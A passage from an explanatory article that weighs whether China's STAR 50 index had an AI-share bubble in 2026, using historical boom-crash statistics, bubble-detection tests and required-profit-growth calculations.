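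These warnings were well timed for Shanghai, but they were about AI shares worldwide, and the Nasdaq kept rising until October. Other experts said the opposite. China Daily's *A shares stay resilient amid global jitters* (2026), published on 30 June, quoted Xia Fanjie of the broker China Securities, who expected a slow bull market. The economist Yang Weiyong rejected the comparison with the dot-com bubble because AI, unlike many internet companies in 2000, already had real uses in many industries. With so many forecasts, somebody was likely to get the date right, but Fama asks whether any method works repeatedly.

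### What usually happens after prices double

Greenwood and colleagues looked for such a method in American share prices from 1926 to 2014. They counted an industry as booming if its shares had at least doubled in two years, had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and had gained at least 50% over five years. They counted a fall of 40% or more from a high within the next two years as a crash. They found 40 booms, 21 of which crashed. In 31 other countries, they found 107 booms and 53 crashes.

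| Two-year gain, both in total and beyond the market's | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| Any period, with or without a boom | 14% | 24% |

Fama was right about average returns. After the 40 American booms, shares rose 7% on average in the first year and had lost that gain by the end of the second. Even the industries that crashed had first gained another 30% on average, so selling at the first warning often meant missing further gains. But Greenwood and colleagues also found that a crash was far more likely after a boom than at other times, which Fama's averages don't show.

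The STAR 50 meets most of their conditions:

| Condition | STAR 50 | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain of at least 100% in two years | At least 150% by 30 June 2026 | Yes |
| At least 100 points more than the market | Just over 100 points on cautious assumptions | Probably |
| Gain of at least 50% in five years | Perhaps 36% | Probably not |
| Fall of at least 40% within two years | 47% in five months | Yes |

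The two-year figures are estimates. The index was at about 650 in September 2024, but the two-year period begins that June, when it was higher. The state radio site 央广网 reported that the index fell about 26% in the 60 trading days after a sharp drop that July, so it may have started as high as 880. From 880, its rise to 2,208 would be about 150%. The Shanghai Composite gained about 50% from its September low, and presumably less from June.

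The five-year condition is meant to exclude shares that are only recovering from a bad period, and the STAR 50's rise was partly such a recovery. 央广网 puts the index's fall between 2021 and 2024 at about 60%, which implies a 2021 high of around 1,600. If it was near that high in mid-2021, it had gained only 36% by its 2026 peak, and Greenwood and colleagues would not have counted this boom. Without the five-year condition, their figures suggest that the chance of a crash was between 50% and 80%.

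Greenwood and colleagues studied industries, and the STAR 50 is an index, but the difference is small here because eight makers of chips and chip equipment accounted for 55% of the index in May (环球网, 2026). A bigger problem is that the STAR 50 is unusually volatile, so its risk of a 40% fall was high even without a boom. However, the study found that booms raised the risk of a crash even among equally volatile industries.

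They also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. In the booms that crashed, prices had more often accelerated towards the end, and younger companies' shares had risen more than older ones'. Prices accelerated in China's boom too, and shares in new companies such as Moore Threads soared. Booms that crashed had also tended to come with many new share offerings, but in China most of the money raised in 2026 came after the peak. Sales growth did not help to distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that didn't, so real sales, which many dot-com companies lacked, would not have given China's boom much protection.

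A crash doesn't prove that the earlier price was irrational. As Greenwood and colleagues point out, investors may sensibly value a new industry more highly with each piece of good news, then lower their valuation when they learn something disappointing.

### A test for explosive prices

The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed another test, which central banks use to watch for bubbles. It looks for prices that rise faster the higher they get, as they would in a resale bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified version of the equation:

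*change in y = α + β × (previous y) + effects of recent changes + noise*

Here *y* can be a share price or, better, the price divided by dividends, which reduces the effect of ordinary company growth. If *β* is zero, the level of *y* does not help predict its next change. If *β* is 0.02 and the other terms are zero, a ratio of 100 tends to rise by 2 in the next period, and a ratio of 200 by 4.

The test has four steps:

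1. Estimate *β* for one stretch of past prices, and calculate how strong the evidence is that it is above zero.
2. Repeat this for many stretches that end on the same day but start on different days, and keep the strongest result.
3. Simulate thousands of price histories that contain no bubble, and find the result that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Move the end date forward through the data. The bubble starts when the real result rises above the simulated limit and ends when it falls back below it.

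*From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026) applies the test to the "Magnificent Seven", the biggest American technology companies, and finds clear signs of a bubble in most of them, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

Two other papers from 2026 criticise the method. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, point out that standard versions assume steady volatility, so a period of wild trading can look like a bubble. They still found bubbles in many AI shares when they used a test that allows for changing volatility, with the strongest signs in Alphabet and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They dated a bubble in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024.

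Chen and colleagues make the more serious criticism that the standard test can mistake a justified rise in prices for a bubble. When a major new technology spreads, profits can grow explosively for a while, and fair share prices will too. In simulations of such a period with no bubble, the test reported one at least 93% of the time, when it should have done so only 5% of the time. The researchers then estimated how much of the rise in real American share prices could be explained by productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested only the rest. They still found a bubble in the Nasdaq from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

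That result doesn't rule out a bubble in AI shares. High share prices can lead companies to invest more and file more patents, so the adjustment may remove part of a real bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they still found signs of a bubble in Tesla and Apple.

None of these papers tests the STAR 50. The index's rise in the three months before its peak looks explosive, but a proper test would need hundreds of prices. It would also have to address Chen and colleagues' criticism, because profits were rising fast too. Finet (2026), in an article promoting a fund, reported that STAR Market profits rose 197.9% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

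### How fast would profits have to grow?

Suppose an investor pays 100 yuan for a share that earns 1 yuan a year, and wants a return of 8% a year. The company pays no dividends, and after ten years its shares trade at 30 times earnings, the same multiple as the Nasdaq 100 in October 2026. To give the investor that return, the share must by then be worth 216 yuan. The company must therefore earn 7.20 yuan per share, which requires earnings per share to grow by 22% a year for ten years.

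In general, if the starting ratio is *P* and the growth lasts *N* years, the required growth rate is:

*g = 1.08 × (P ÷ 30)^(1/N) − 1*

| Starting price-earnings ratio | Growth needed for 5 years | For 10 years | For 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 (Reuters, at the peak) | 65% a year | 34% a year | 24% a year |
| 100 (Reuters, late October) | 37% a year | 22% a year | 17% a year |
| 53 (late November, without loss-making companies) | 21% a year | 14% a year | 12% a year |

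If investors end up paying only 20 times earnings, a share bought at 100 times earnings needs earnings growth of 27% a year for ten years. A company that issues new shares needs even faster growth in total profit, because the profit is split among more shares. If it issues 3% more shares each year, its total profit has to grow by about 25% a year for earnings per share to grow by 22%.

The price in late October was high but not absurd. Profits at STAR 50 companies rose 126% in the first nine months of 2026. If they grew at that rate for a full year, they would then need to grow about 14% a year over the following nine years. But chip profits rise and fall with shortages, so some of this growth may be temporary.

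Prices at the peak are much harder to defend. Even if profits had tripled within a year, as analysts expected, they would then have had to grow by 22% a year for another nine years to justify those prices. Single companies have grown that fast for that long, but the STAR 50's 50 companies would have had to do so on average. Several of them compete for the same customers, so they can't all fully succeed.

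The peak looks less extreme by the Shanghai Stock Exchange's method, which uses 2025 profits and leaves out loss-making companies. On 12 June the exchange put the STAR 50 at 1,663 points and 95.1 times earnings. With the same profits and companies, the ratio would have been about 126 on 30 June, roughly half Reuters's figure. This method makes the index look cheaper than it is, since anyone who buys an index fund also pays for the loss-making companies. Still, how overpriced the STAR 50 was depends heavily on how one counts those companies' losses.

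### Were people buying in order to sell?

The exchange's figures also show that STAR Market shares were changing hands quickly. In the week to 12 June, investors traded 2.06 trillion yuan of them, about 15% of the board's total value, compared with about 8% for Shanghai's main board. At that pace, trading on the STAR Market would equal its total value in less than seven weeks. Founders and other long-term owners rarely sell, so the remaining shares must have changed hands even faster.

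Fast trading is weak evidence of a bubble. An investor who plans to sell in a few weeks has little reason to estimate profits in 2035, but Greenwood and colleagues found high turnover in booms whether or not they ended in a crash.

Some professional investors were also selling or preparing to sell. In mid-July, Hedgeweek's *China hedge funds begin trimming AI winners* (2026) reported that Everlead and Hunjin, two funds that had made large gains from AI shares, were starting to sell. Everlead's growth fund had returned 164% by the end of May. Several managers still believed in AI as a long-term investment but were watching for events that might lead them to sell much more. Taking profits is normal, but investors who wait to sell depend on others to keep buying.

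On 1 July, the STAR 50 briefly touched 2,255.25, and several popular shares peaked at strange prices. 中国证券报's *科创50午后回调，一度跌超3%* (2026) listed one high at 111.11 yuan, another at 333.33, and SMIC's at 166.88. Eight is a lucky number in China, and investors were soon discussing the pattern. It suggests that some people chose their selling prices for how the numbers looked, although investors everywhere like round or memorable numbers.

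### What investors and analysts call it

The fund managers who told Reuters that there was a bubble had different reasons. Dong Baozhen thought investors' behaviour had turned a healthy rise into speculation, which could be true even if the companies do well. Wang Zhuo expected a price war to destroy future profits, so he would be right only if profits disappoint, and they hadn't by October.

Goldman Sachs and William Bratton of BNP Paribas Securities were more optimistic, but neither claimed in the Reuters article that there had been no bubble. A share can be good value in October even if it was far too expensive in June. Goldman's recommendation of Innolight and CXMT is also weak evidence about the STAR 50, because neither company was in the index. CXMT was much cheaper than the index, at about 17 times its annualised nine-month profit in mid-October. At that price, the main danger was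 a fall in memory prices.

Schwartz quotes a milder description, a "repricing of crowded" AI trades. A trade is crowded when too many investors own the same shares, so few buyers are left when some of them sell. Prices can then fall a long way without anyone changing their mind about the companies. The heavy borrowing to buy Innolight, and the equally heavy selling later, fit this description well. But a crowded trade doesn't rule out a bubble, since investors may have bought those shares because they expected others to follow.

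Most of these people have money at stake. Goldman and BNP Paribas earn fees when clients trade, and Goldman also helps companies sell shares. Fund managers may want lower prices if they are waiting to buy, and those who missed the boom have to explain why to their clients. Reuters didn't report which shares Dong and Wang held.

An article in 金融界 on 29 October promoted a STAR 50 fund by describing what happened after 12 earlier falls of more than 15% within about a month. Sixty trading days after the low, the index was higher in 10 of the 12 cases, with a median gain of 8.4%. But nobody recognises a low on the day, and an investor who buys before it will do worse. 金融界's *科创50创去年9月以来新低，较年内高位回撤45%* (2026) reported that the index traded as low as 1,224 on 29 October. Four weeks later it closed more than 4% below that level.

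### What would count as "burst"?

The size of the fall is undisputed, and it was deeper than the minimum Greenwood and colleagues set. It took less than five months, while the index's previous big fall took more than three years.

A deep fall isn't enough to show that a bubble has burst, because some shares recover quickly. Nvidia lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022, but by May 2023 it was above its old high. The Nasdaq, by contrast, took 15 years to regain its high of March 2000, and the Shanghai Composite has never regained its high of October 2007. The STAR 50 didn't pass its 2020 record until May 2026.

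The November rally was too small to settle whether the bubble had burst. The index closed at 1,397.74 on 2 December, according to 中金在线's *科创50指数收盘涨近2% 华为昇腾概念股掀涨停潮* (2026). That was 37% below its June peak, and it would have had to rise 58% to return there. Two days earlier it had been at about 1,420, judging from a price reported by 东方财富网. Many traders would call that a new bull market, because it was more than 20% above November's low.

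Large rallies are common while bubbles burst. The Nasdaq gained about 35% between late May and mid-July 2000, then lost nearly three-quarters of its value over the next two years. In China, the rally of July 2015 lasted only two weeks. The latest rally was faltering too by 4 December 2026, when only banks and liquor makers held up well, 배 reported.

The Star's *China stocks surge most in two years* (2026) linked the rally to the government's call for more buying by state-backed investors. If that was the cause, people were paying more because they expected a big buyer to arrive, much as they would in a resale bubble. State support may also have made the shares less risky and therefore worth somewhat more, but it did not help chip companies earn the profits needed to justify their share prices.

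A reasonable rule would be that the bubble has burst if the index stays below its old high for two years, the period Greenwood and colleagues used for crashes. By that rule, the earliest the bubble could count as burst is 30 June 2028.
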